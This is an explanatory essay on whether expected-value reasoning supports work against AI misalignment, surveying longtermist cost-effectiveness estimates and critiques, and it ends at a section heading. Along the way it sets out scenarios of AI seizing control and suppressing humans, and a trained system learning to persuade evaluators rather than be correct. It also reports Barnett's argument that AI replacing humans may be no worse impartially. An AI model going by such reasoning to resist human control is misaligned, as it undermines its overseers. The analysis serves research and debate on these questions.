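# Does expected-value reasoning favour reducing AI misalignment when long-run effects are unknown?

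## What does it mean to ask whether reducing AI misalignment is better than not?

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the uses of money and time that do the most good, consider reducing misalignment one of the best. Their main reason is its potential effect on the far future. AI systems more capable than humans might one day take control from them permanently, and a vast number of beings may live after that point, so even slightly reducing the chance of this could matter a great deal. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now.

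Some people who share the aim reject the conclusion because they doubt that a future run by AI would be worse than one run by humans, or that the work lowers the risk. Others think nobody can justify a comparison in either direction. To follow the dispute, readers need to know what the sides are comparing and in what units.

### Expected value and impartial welfare

The expected value (EV) of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a charity has the money for one of two programmes:

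- Programme A has a 10% chance of saving 200 lives and otherwise saves nobody: 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 0 = 20 lives.
- Programme B saves 15 lives for certain: 1 × 15 = 15 lives.

A has the higher EV, although nine times out of ten it saves nobody. If the charity picks A and the programme fails, the failure does not show that the choice was a mistake, because EV depends on what the charity could know when it chose. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use the concept in the same way. They judge which options are best by their prospects, given the information available at the time, and not by how things turn out.

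EV reasoning needs a measure of value. Here the measure is impartial welfare, meaning the total wellbeing of all sentient beings, whatever their species, substrate (such as brain tissue or computer chips), place or time. A child born in the year 3000 counts as much as a child next door. Greaves and MacAskill come close to this measure by equating value with total welfare. The future people they count include descendants of another species, or ones with no biology at all, as long as their moral status is at least comparable to that of humans. But they leave farm animals out of their benchmark for present-day charity, to avoid comparing welfare across species. A fully impartial total has to include those animals. It also has to include AI systems, if any are sentient, even those whose goals are not the ones their makers wanted.

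### Misalignment and takeover

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, compares three definitions of misalignment that differ in the details. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales apply the word to goals that are undesirable from a human perspective. Joe Carlsmith applies it to unintended behaviour that comes from problems with a system's objectives, and Leonard Dung to any system whose goals or values don't match the intended ones. On Thorstad's reading, all three share the idea of goals or behaviour that are unintended or undesirable from a human perspective.

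An AI's behaviour can be undesirable without being unintended, though. An AI that carries out a cruel ruler's wishes does what its user intends, so it is aligned by the test of intention. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that even a fully aligned superhuman system will pursue bad outcomes if the humans behind it have thoughtless or malicious goals. Removing misalignment therefore does not guarantee a good future.

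The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence written for policymakers, describes two ways misalignment can arise. In goal misspecification, developers train a system on an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing the evaluators that it was right, but its answers were correct no more often. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns the wrong general rule from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that such faults are hard to foresee because training rewards a system's behaviour, and the reasons for that behaviour remain largely unknown.

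An AI can be misaligned without being dangerous. Thorstad observes that a system that valued humans drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned. The longtermist argument concerns a far more extreme case, in which AI is capable of taking control from humans. The outcome to avoid is AI takeover, meaning the permanent loss of human control over the future to misaligned AI, with or without human extinction. "Loss of control" is a broader term, which in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) also covers temporary episodes.

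*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the usual argument that bad goals would lead to takeover, which is that AI systems acting towards goals that conflict with human interests may prefer a world in which they are fully in control. Thorstad replies that wanting some power is very different from seeking so much of it that humanity loses everything, and that the leading arguments do not show that the first would lead to the second. Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Someone who thinks takeover is very unlikely will think that reducing misalignment can lower its probability only slightly, which limits how much good the work can do.

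The word "alignment" also covers different kinds of work. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three ideals in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*: that AI systems reliably do the tasks people give them, that they do not worsen undesirable social trends, and that they do not take over. Progress on one can hinder another. Getting chatbots to invent fewer facts makes them more reliable and may reduce misinformation, but a researcher worried about takeover may object because it also makes them more competent. So we can't evaluate whether "alignment work" is good until we specify which work we mean.

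### A better world and a better act

People often confuse two comparisons. One is between a future with misalignment and one without it. The other is between working against misalignment and not doing so.

Someone can be sure that a world without misaligned AI would be better and still doubt that a given research grant, campaign or career makes the world better. Similarly, a patient is better off without a disease, but it does not follow that they should take a particular drug. The drug may fail or even worsen the disease, its side effects may be worse than the symptoms, and the money might have bought a better treatment.

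Comparing acts also requires specifying what "not" means. Greaves and MacAskill measure benefits against a status quo in which the money or time is wasted, and add that their argument doesn't require this baseline to be special. Their main comparison is with spending the same money on bednets against malaria, which by their figures saves a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. A student choosing a career makes the same kind of comparison with other alternatives, perhaps medicine or a job in government.

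Every alternative to reducing AI misalignment also has long-run effects. A child saved by a bednet grows up, works, votes and may have children, with effects that continue for centuries. Greaves and MacAskill explicitly exclude these effects from their figure for bednets, which is a benchmark for the near future only. A complete impartial comparison has to include them, along with the long-run effects of doing nothing. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) compares acting with inaction but gives inaction no privileged status. He asks only whether there is a reason to act rather than not.

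### The formula

First some notation. Let W be the option of working against misalignment and N the option of not doing so, whatever that amounts to in the case at hand. Divide the ways the future could go into a list of futures F, such that exactly one of them will come about. Write p(F | W) for the probability of a future if one does the work, p(F | N) for its probability if one does not, and v(F) for the total welfare it contains. Then

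EV(W) = Σ p(F | W) × v(F)

EV(N) = Σ p(F | N) × v(F)

where Σ means "add up over all the futures on the list". Subtract the second line from the first and write Δp(F) for p(F | W) − p(F | N), the change that the work makes to a future's probability:

EV(W) − EV(N) = Σ Δp(F) × v(F)

The value of an intervention is the change in each future's probability times the value of that future, summed over all futures. DiGiovanni uses this structure to assess research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems in check even if they are misaligned. He considers four futures. In the first, AI systems that have disempowered humans fix the values of a civilisation that spreads through space. In the second, relatively benevolent humans fix those values, and in the third, relatively malevolent humans do. The fourth is a catch-all for every other possibility.

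The formula assumes that the work changes how likely each future is without changing how good that future would be. This is reasonable if the futures differ in their lock-in, an event after which the broad course of the future, such as who controls it and with what values, no longer changes. Greaves and MacAskill build their argument on a similar idea, the persistent state, which is a condition that the world can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time once it gets there. An act that makes a better persistent state more likely has effects that do not fade, unlike those of most acts, which may fade. Where the assumption fails, we can fix it by dividing the futures more finely. If a project would leave takeover exactly as likely but make the AI in charge somewhat kinder, then "takeover by a kinder AI" and "takeover by a harsher AI" should be treated as separate futures.

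Some consequences follow from the arithmetic alone. Since the probabilities add up to 1 under either option, the changes must add up to zero, and whatever probability the work takes from one future has to go somewhere else. It also makes no difference if every future turns out to be better by the same amount than one had supposed, because that amount cancels. So it is not enough to show that takeover would be terrible. It has to be worse than whatever takes its place. If human control (H) and takeover (T) were the only two futures, the formula would shrink to

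EV(W) − EV(N) = Δp(H) × [v(H) − v(T)]

and the sign would depend on both factors: whether the work makes human control more likely, and whether human control is better.

### Two ways to fail

In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (2025), DiGiovanni names the two conditions behind these factors and credits the framework to Anni Leskelä. Outcome robustness means that the intended change would make the world better overall. Implementation robustness means that an intervention produces the intended change without side effects that outweigh it. An intervention could fail the second condition by pushing the target the wrong way, or by pushing it the right way but disturbing something else that matters more.

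A toy example with three futures shows each failure. Let a war that ends civilisation have value 0 throughout. The other numbers are arbitrary.

| Case | Δp, human control | Δp, AI takeover | Δp, war | v, human control | v, AI takeover | EV(W) − EV(N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All goes as intended | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0 | 100 | 20 | +0.8 |
| Outcome robustness fails | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0 | 40 | 60 | −0.2 |
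| Implementation fails, type (i) | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0 | 100 | 20 | −0.8 |
| Implementation fails, type (ii) | 0 | −0.01 | +0.01 | 100 | 20 | −0.2 |

In the second row, the work achieves what its supporters hoped, but the outcome is worse because the AI's future would have held more welfare. DiGiovanni gives the example of space settlement. He finds it unclear whether settlement by humans is better than settlement by misaligned AI, because these two broad categories could differ in so many ways. For the third row, he suggests that safety work could make AI companies complacent and so raise the risk of human disempowerment. For the last row, it could increase the chance of extinction from another cause, such as a great power war with new weapons of mass destruction. The negative result in that row depends on the assumption that a world under AI control still contains some welfare. If that world's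 value were −20, the same shift in probabilities would give +0.2.

Two failures can cancel out. With the values from the second row and the probabilities from the third, the work backfires and makes takeover more likely, yet the result is +0.2. This lucky result does not make the intervention robust. For DiGiovanni, an intervention is robust to the extent that the argument for it does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate. A robust intervention can still have side effects, since these may be good or too small to outweigh the gain.

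### Four possible answers

Someone who estimates the probability and value of each possible future might find that working against misalignment is clearly better than the alternative, because the difference in expected value is positive on any reasonable estimates. Greaves and MacAskill are close to this view. Using estimates they regard as highly conservative, they still find that $100 spent on this work has far more expected benefit than $100 spent on bednets.

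Someone might also think, as a modest best guess, that reducing AI misalignment is better than not. Their estimates give it positive expected value, but they admit that plausible changes to those estimates would make it negative. If they maximise expected value, they still have a reason to do the work, though a less stable one. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that people who rely on best guesses about all consequences ought to take into account as many strange and remote considerations as they can.

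Work to reduce AI misalignment might also be worse than not doing it. Someone might believe this because they think the work backfires, or because they think the future it protects is not worth protecting. Thorstad mentions reasons one might deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, such as that our descendants might suffer, or that the beings who replaced us might be wiser and more numerous. These reasons do not establish that preventing takeover does harm, but an argument that it does would start from them.

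The remaining answer is that the two acts are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. (Exact equality is also possible, but it would take a remarkable coincidence.) DiGiovanni defends this answer, arguing that the sum is positive under some reasonable estimates and negative under others, and that there is no justified way to weigh those estimates. So when he denies that the work is better than inaction, he is not claiming that inaction is better or just as good.

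We can be very uncertain about the far future and still be able to compare options. The charity in the opening example was uncertain whether Programme A would save anyone, but it could still compare A with B. It could have done so even without knowing the odds. Suppose it had reason to think the chance of success was equally likely to be 5% or 15%. The average is 10%, so the EV is still 20 lives. EV can therefore handle uncertainty about probabilities as well as outcomes. To conclude that we cannot compare the options, we would also need to show that nothing justifies any particular weighting of the possibilities, or any range of weightings narrow enough to settle the sign of the difference in EV. That may be true of the far future, but it needs its own argument, because the difficulty of predicting the future is not enough reason to go beyond a modest best guess.

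Incomparability also makes it matter more which alternative the work is compared with. If the value of every option is an ordinary number, and the work is better than doing nothing but bednets are not, then the work is better than bednets. DiGiovanni points out that this inference can fail when some options are incomparable. The work could be better than doing nothing while bednets are incomparable with both, and then impartial welfare gives no reason to prefer the work to bednets.

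All four answers are about which act is better for impartial welfare, and a person may have other reasons to act. Philosophers call claims about what is better axiological and claims about what someone ought to do deontic. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson treats longtermism as an axiological claim, which does not say that we ought to do what is best for the long-term future. Because the two kinds of claim are separate, people can still have ordinary reasons to act if the answer is "incomparable". DiGiovanni notes that rules such as avoiding dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide people who have no idea which act has the better total consequences.

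## Why do longtermists expect so much value from reducing misalignment?

Longtermists who think that working to reduce misalignment is clearly better than the alternative usually argue that the future could hold a vast number of beings and that AI could soon determine its course. They add that misaligned AI could make that course much worse, and that work done now can make misalignment less likely.

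### From astronomical waste to AI safety

The argument grew out of an essay about delay. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated what humanity loses for every century that it puts off settling space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). Advanced computers running on the energy of one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer. So the supercluster could support about

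10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

human minds at once, and each century of delay costs about that many lives. If only biological humans count, with 10 billion of them around an average star, the supercluster could still hold 10²³.

Bostrom concluded from this that someone who wants the largest expected number of good lives should care far more about safety than about developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing people do now is likely to speed up settlement by more than years or decades. An existential catastrophe, which destroys intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically cuts its potential, could mean losing all of that time. He calculated that reducing this risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years (1% of a billion years is 10 million). He thought the answer would be less clear for people who give no weight to lives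 that might never begin. They would have to balance safety against speed, because faster progress might save people alive today from dying of old age.

Later writers made the same argument with different numbers. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who in 2013 expected civilisation to last 10 billion years. On that estimate, cutting the probability of its end by one in a million would add 10,000 expected years.

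Misaligned AI doesn't quite fit the original argument. An asteroid could leave the universe empty, but an AI that took over might settle the stars itself and fill them with sentient AI systems. Greaves and MacAskill therefore treat AI separately from extinction. They expect a very large population whether or not AI takes over, so reducing misalignment mainly affects how well those lives go. They count this as an advantage because the argument no longer depends on the controversial premise that it is bad if happy people never come to exist. It does assume that those lives would go worse under a misaligned AI.

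### Why AI might settle the course

Greaves and MacAskill give two scenarios in which AI could bring about a lock-in.

In one scenario, developers build an AI as capable as a human, and it designs better and better versions of itself. Whatever its goals, it can pursue them better with more resources and if no one can switch it off, so it has reason to take over and to eliminate or suppress humans. In the other, an authoritarian state gets superintelligence first. Its ruler uses AI police and armies to end all opposition, then hands power to an AI with the same ideology. An AI in charge could copy itself, would not age and could monitor all of society, so its rule might last as long as civilisation.

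Greaves and MacAskill's cost-effectiveness figures are for AI catastrophes in general, including cases like the ruler's, where the AI is not misaligned. They also consider both technical safety research and policy. So only part of the value they find comes from work to reduce misalignment.

### How many lives $100 saves

Greaves and MacAskill estimate the number of future lives using scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years with 10 billion lives per century, there will be 10¹⁴ future lives. Settling the Solar System would raise this to 10²⁷, and spreading digital minds across the Milky Way would raise it to 10⁴⁵. The expected number depends mostly on the largest scenarios, even if they are unlikely. Giving a probability of only 0.01% to biological humans filling the Milky Way, which would mean 10³⁶ lives, adds 10³² to the expected number.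 A 50% chance of no future lives at all only halves it.

Greaves and MacAskill adopt a main estimate of 10²⁴ lives, which they consider lower than any reasonable estimate should be. They also test a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted one of 10¹⁴, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds altogether. They then compare three ways of spending money, with these results in lives per $100:

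| Use of the money | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Preventing AI catastrophe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Bednets save 0.025 lives per $100, and AI safety work is the only one of the three causes that saves more than that on every estimate. It also has the weakest evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

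Their AI figure comes from four inputs:

- The probability of an AI catastrophe in the coming century, at least as bad as human extinction, is 0.1%.
- Spending $1 billion carefully would prevent 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen.
- $100 does a ten-millionth as much as $1 billion.
- The catastrophe would cost the equivalent of all future lives, 10¹⁴ on the restricted estimate.

Multiplying the first two gives 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, a reduction in risk of one in 100,000 for $1 billion. For $100 it is one in a trillion, and

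10⁻¹² × 10¹⁴ = 100 lives.

The 0.1% figure is deliberately low. Greaves and MacAskill put the usual range of expert judgement at 1–10%. They cite a 2018 paper that surveyed 352 AI researchers and a 2008 survey at a conference on catastrophic risks, both of which found a median of 5%. Both surveys are much older than today's AI systems and asked about broader outcomes than takeover by misaligned AI. Since experts still disagree widely, trying a range of probabilities is more useful than picking one.

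| What changes | Probability of catastrophe | Share prevented by $1 billion | Future lives | Lives per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 1% | 10¹⁴ | 100 |
| Catastrophe is likelier | 10% | 1% | 10¹⁴ | 10,000 |
| Catastrophe is as likely as not | 50% | 1% | 10¹⁴ | 50,000 |
| Catastrophe is less likely | 0.001% | 1% | 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| Money achieves less | 0.1% | 0.001% | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 |
| Both are lower | 0.001% | 0.001% | 10¹⁴ | 0.001 |
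| The future is one century long | 0.1% | 1% | 10¹⁰ | 0.01 |

With the original probabilities, the work matches bednets if there are 25 billion future lives, or two and a half centuries' worth at 10 billion per century, so it does not need an astronomical future to compete. It falls short of bednets when several inputs are low together, as in the row where the risk and the effect of the money are both 0.001%. Greaves and MacAskill discuss this combination and call it unreasonable, though they accept that their judgement is contentious.

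The probability of takeover is much debated, but it matters less here than the share of the risk that money prevents. Someone who already accepts a probability of 0.1% can multiply the expected value by at most 1,000 by raising it to 100%. The share prevented could be a thousandth of what Greaves and MacAskill suppose, or less. It could also be negative if the work backfires, and then a larger future would increase the expected harm.

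That share also depends on how much others already spend. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) describes the standard case as a claim about the present marginal value of reducing a small set of risks. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, they could name only one major foundation with AI safety and policy as a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year on them. If the best projects get money first, each further billion buys less. A later version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), but the figures above are from 2021 and need updating for a field of a different size.

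### What if the effect does not last?

The calculation so far depends on the assumption that preventing a catastrophe secures the whole future. But humans who avoid a takeover in 2035 might lose control in 2100 anyway, in which case the work would have delayed it by 65 years. A takeover might also be temporary. The benefit is long-lasting only if the good state that the work brings about and the bad state that it prevents would both persist.

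Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* builds this into a model that compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is to fund public health programmes in poor countries, which yields 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. The other is to reduce existential risk, for example through research on pandemics, in the hope that civilisation still exists in a thousand years when it otherwise would not.

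After that date, "exogenous nullifying events" can cancel the difference the money made. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation it saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might evolve or arrive and take its place. If such events occur at a constant rate r per year, the probability that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). At a rate of one in 10,000 per year, 37% of the expected effect remains after 10,000 years and almost nothing after 100,000.

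If humanity stays on Earth, the expected value of the effort is roughly

p × v ÷ r

where p is the increase in the probability of survival, v is the value of civilisation per year and 1/r is the average wait for a nullifying event. (This holds as long as the wait is much shorter than the 500 million years for which Tarsney assumes Earth stays habitable.) He sets v at 6 billion QALYs. To get p, he supposes that all of humanity's labour for a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys its proportional share. That makes p only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. With one nullifying event per million years, the effort is worth

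2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ × 10⁶ = 120 QALYs,

far below the 10,000 from public health.

Tarsney's other model has humanity spreading through space at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people around each star. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, so a lasting effect becomes much more valuable. Taking the value of the health programme as 1, he finds:

| Average wait for a nullifying event | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
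|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

With space settlement, reducing existential risk has the higher expected value if events that would cancel its long-run effects occur at a rate below about 0.000135 per year, or one in 7,400 years. Without settlement, the rate must be below 0.000000012 per year, or one in about 83 million years. Tarsney finds the first condition plausible but not obvious, and the second extremely demanding.

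These thresholds depend on p, for which Tarsney chose a very pessimistic value. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of one in 100,000 for $1 billion implies one in 100 million for $1 million, which is 500,000 times his value. If we use that figure in the Earth-bound model, ignoring the difference in dates, reducing risk beats public health spending whenever nullifying events happen less than about once every 170 years. So the effects need not last long if we accept Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, but with an estimate closer to Tarsney's, the case for reducing risk requires either extreme persistence or space settlement.

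### Does high risk make the work more valuable?

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that, across a range of assumptions, reducing the danger to humanity is less valuable when humanity is in more danger, though the opposite seems natural. Surviving one danger is worth less if many others follow.

A simple model shows why. Suppose the risk of extinction is q in every century, and each century that humanity survives contains 10 billion lives. If it gets through this century, it can expect 1/q centuries in all, counting this one. Now let $1 billion remove 1% of this century's risk. The gain is

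0.01 × q × 1/q = 0.01 centuries.

The risk per century, q, cancels out because a higher risk gives the work more to prevent but leaves less future to save. Whether q is 20% or 0.1%, $1 billion adds the equivalent of 100 million lives, or 10 per $100, provided that all of this century's risk comes from AI. If the money removes a fixed amount of risk rather than a fixed proportion, a higher q makes the work less valuable. With Greaves and MacAskill's figure of a one in 100,000 reduction and a constant risk of 20% per century, $100 saves 0.05 lives, only twice as many as the same money spent on bednets.

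Longtermists can answer that the risk will not stay constant. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, it is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. If it were 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, the same 1% reduction would be worth two centuries of civilisation, or 2,000 lives per $100. Thorstad doubts that the hypothesis has good support. Tarsney considers it plausible but highly speculative, noting that most existential risks that worry people today were unimaginable a hundred years ago. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but perhaps not much against AI or engineered pathogens.

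Longtermists who expect a lock-in have a more specific reason to believe that risk will fall, since few events after it could change who controls the future. But the astronomical value of reducing misalignment then depends on a disputed forecast about AI.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, replies that even a constant risk may be much lower than pessimists suppose. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested that his colleague Nicholas Stern had overestimated the risk by at least a factor of ten. If the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%, humanity would last 1,000 years on average in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Its expected future is then 5,500 years, most of which comes from the lower-risk case. This reply works against someone who is unsure how high the risk is, but someone confident that it is high and will remain so can still accept Thorstad's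 conclusion. That person may have reason to prefer risk-reduction work to bednets, but only if $1 billion removes about 1% of the risk, and even then the work is at most hundreds of times more valuable in the simple model.

### Does the case rest on tiny probabilities?

Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save no one. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it requires such gambles however small the probability. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour imagines a mugger who uses research on existential risk to exploit someone who maximises expected utility.

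The chance that a particular sum of money prevents takeover is small, even though takeover itself is not a tiny probability on most of the estimates above. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing it. They point out that it doesn't seem fanatical to wear a helmet for a 35-mile bicycle ride, which carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. A donor who gives $10,000, however, has a one-in-10-billion chance of making the difference. Greaves and MacAskill concede that the fanaticism objection has more force here, and they list it among the weakest points of their case.

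If we ignored every probability below one in a million, a government or large foundation could still spend $1 billion on reducing misalignment, and the restricted estimate of the future, which needs no exotic scenario, would still give 100 lives per $100. But an individual with $10,000 to donate would have no reason to give, because their chance of making a difference would fall below the threshold. Since 100,000 such donors together supply $1 billion, each would ignore a contribution to something that, under the same rule, they should value as a group. A defender of the rule could apply it to what people do together, but would then have to say which people count as acting together.

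Rules like this also have general drawbacks. Greaves and MacAskill cite a result by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who start with a guaranteed benefit and repeatedly make it slightly less likely but far larger. Any theory that avoids fanaticism and ranks the options consistently implies that at least one of these steps is not worth taking, however much larger the benefit becomes.

Small probabilities also matter because nobody knows how long the effects of reducing risk would last. The rate of nullifying events is unknown, so an expected value has to average over the possible rates, and the lowest rates contribute most of the total. In Tarsney's model, a one-in-a-million probability that humanity settles space and faces only one such event per million years is enough to make risk reduction worth 47 times as much as the health programme. Tarsney concludes that the longtermist case is robust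 for those who accept tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. For those who do not, it may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but far from obvious. The case therefore needs tiny probabilities of a huge future only if one is pessimistic about how much the work achieves or how long its effects last.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on premises that critics of the case reject:

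- **Takeover is about as bad as extinction.** The calculation counts every future life as lost, even if the AI's future would contain many beings with good lives.
- **The alternative is good.** Humans who keep control use it to create a future with much more welfare than suffering.
- **The work has the intended effect overall.** It lowers the probability of takeover without raising other risks that matter as much.
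- **The effect lasts.** Neither human control nor AI control would soon give way to the other.
- **Single numbers are good enough.** The probabilities may be rough, but they are not so arbitrary that other reasonable ones would reverse the result. Greaves and MacAskill think that no plausible degree of imprecision would do so.
- **Future welfare counts in full.** Even a modest yearly discount on welfare, merely because it comes later, would defeat the argument.
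- **The comparison is fair.** The work on AI gets credit for its long-run effects, and bednets do not.

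## Would a future run by misaligned AI contain less welfare than one run by humans?

Unlike an asteroid that ends civilisation, AI systems that replaced humans would probably build a civilisation of their own. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett (2024) argues that someone who counts all sentient beings equally therefore needs a further reason to think a future under AI control would be worse.

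Barnett has since called the usual case for slowing AI speciesist, meaning that it favours beings because of their species. He thinks that people who make this case value the human species as a category over the individuals in it. Every human generation dies and leaves the world to a new one with different values, and he sees replacement by AI as a similar change. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he calls the preference for "human values" over "AI values" largely arbitrary from an impartial perspective.

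This is a fair objection to anyone who wants humans in charge simply because they are human. But someone might instead predict that humans would produce more welfare, and that prediction gives no extra weight to human welfare. Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could prefer human control on such grounds, and he mentions several that would do:

- AIs might not be conscious, or might create fewer conscious beings than humans would.
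- Misaligned AI might cause immense suffering.
- Humans might be more likely than AIs to pursue utilitarian goals.

His complaint is that effective altruists rarely give evidence for any of these. (He also thinks that alignment is clearly good for people alive today, which is a separate reason to work on it.)

### How much depends on the answer

Let r be the expected welfare of the AI-run future divided by that of the human-run future, and assume for now that the human-run future is good on balance. The formula for two futures then becomes

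EV(W) − EV(N) = Δp(H) × v(H) × (1 − r)

so the value of preventing takeover shrinks in proportion as r approaches 1. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate was 100 lives per $100. If we treat all of the catastrophes behind that figure as takeovers, it changes with r like this:

| r | The AI-run future contains | Lives per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | as much net suffering as the human-run future has net welfare | 200 |
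| 0 | no net welfare | 100 |
| 0.5 | half as much welfare | 50 |
| 0.9 | nine-tenths as much | 10 |
| 1 | the same amount | 0 |
| 1.5 | half as much again | −50 |
| 10 | ten times as much | −900 |

On these inputs, the work beats bednets, which save 0.025 lives per $100, as long as r is below 0.99975. If the money achieved a thousandth as much, r would have to be below 0.75. So for someone who accepts the original inputs, the work beats bednets whether the AI-run future is slightly worse than the human-run one or worthless, but not if it is better.

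Even if the AI-run future would very probably be worthless, r can be above 1. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it contains no welfare and a 10% chance that it contains 20 times as much as the human-run future. Then r is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2. Barnett makes a similar point when he says that AIs might be more conscious than humans, or might get more moral value out of each unit of energy. Doubts about AI welfare lower r only if the chance of AI welfare on a far larger scale doesn't offset them.

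### Would the AIs be conscious?

If welfare requires subjective experience, an AI civilisation without any would have none, however large it grew. (Some utilitarians count satisfied preferences instead, and Barnett notes that consciousness might then matter much less.)

The evidence about existing systems is mixed. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, asked experts whether language models from 2024 had various features that could indicate consciousness. They used 206 of these indicators, such as whether a system represents itself differently from other things. They then worked out what the answers would imply under 13 perspectives on consciousness. Starting each time from a one-in-six probability that the system is conscious, they got these averages when they gave all perspectives equal weight:

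| System | Probability of consciousness |
|---|---|
| Humans | 85% |
| Chickens | 47% |
| 2024 language models | 8% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 0.6% |

Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that the models have an 8% chance of being conscious, because the starting probability was largely arbitrary. How far the evidence moved that probability is more useful. The evidence was 0.43 times as likely if the models were conscious as if they were not, which would lower a starting probability of 50% to about 30%. The results for language models also varied by perspective, with 2% on a view that stresses similarity to biological organisms and 57% on one that stresses complex cognition.

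*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) uses a different model and reports an even wider spread, with illustrative assessments of consciousness in current language models running from below 1% to roughly 80%. Much of the difference comes from whether one thinks consciousness depends on behaviour, computation, the physical causes inside the system, a living body, or a body's relationship with its surroundings. The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects the computational view and argues that consciousness is a property of living systems, in a prize-winning essay described in Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*.

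An AI that could take control from humans would be far more capable than the language models of 2024. Chandaria and colleagues find that many indicators of consciousness overlap with features that general intelligence needs, so on some theories more capable systems will be stronger candidates for consciousness. According to *The state of AI consciousness research* (2026), a survey of experiments in the field, a group led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long concluded that no current AI is a strong candidate but that building one looks feasible with current techniques. Both findings somewhat support Barnett's guess that sufficiently sophisticated minds tend to be conscious. He adds that consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm.

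But none of this research shows that misaligned AI is less likely to be conscious than aligned AI. The indicators concern how a system processes information or what it is made of, not whether it has the goals its developers wanted. This matters because humans who kept control might also fill the galaxy with digital minds.

Take the figures that Greaves and MacAskill use for the Milky Way, which are 10⁴⁵ lives if digital minds settle it and 10³⁶ if biological humans do. Suppose there is a 50% chance that computers can be conscious at all. Suppose also that humans would create as many digital minds as the AIs would and treat them equally well. Then the expected numbers of conscious lives are

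human-run: 0.5 × 10⁴⁵ + 0.5 × 10³⁶

AI-run: 0.5 × 10⁴⁵ + 0.5 × 0

The second total is smaller by only one part in a billion. Even if the chance that computers can be conscious were 1%, the gap would be only about one part in ten million. If the future were instead confined to Earth, with as many AIs under AI control as humans under human control, r would equal the probability that the AIs are conscious, assuming their lives went as well as human ones. So doubt about whether computers can be conscious strongly favours human control only if one leaves out the digital futures, which contain most of the expected lives.

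A future run by humans could still contain more welfare if some kinds of computer can be conscious and others can't. Humans who cared about this could find out which designs are conscious and build those. AIs with no interest in experience might choose whatever design worked best. The comparison then depends on what each civilisation would be trying to do.

### Welfare as a by-product

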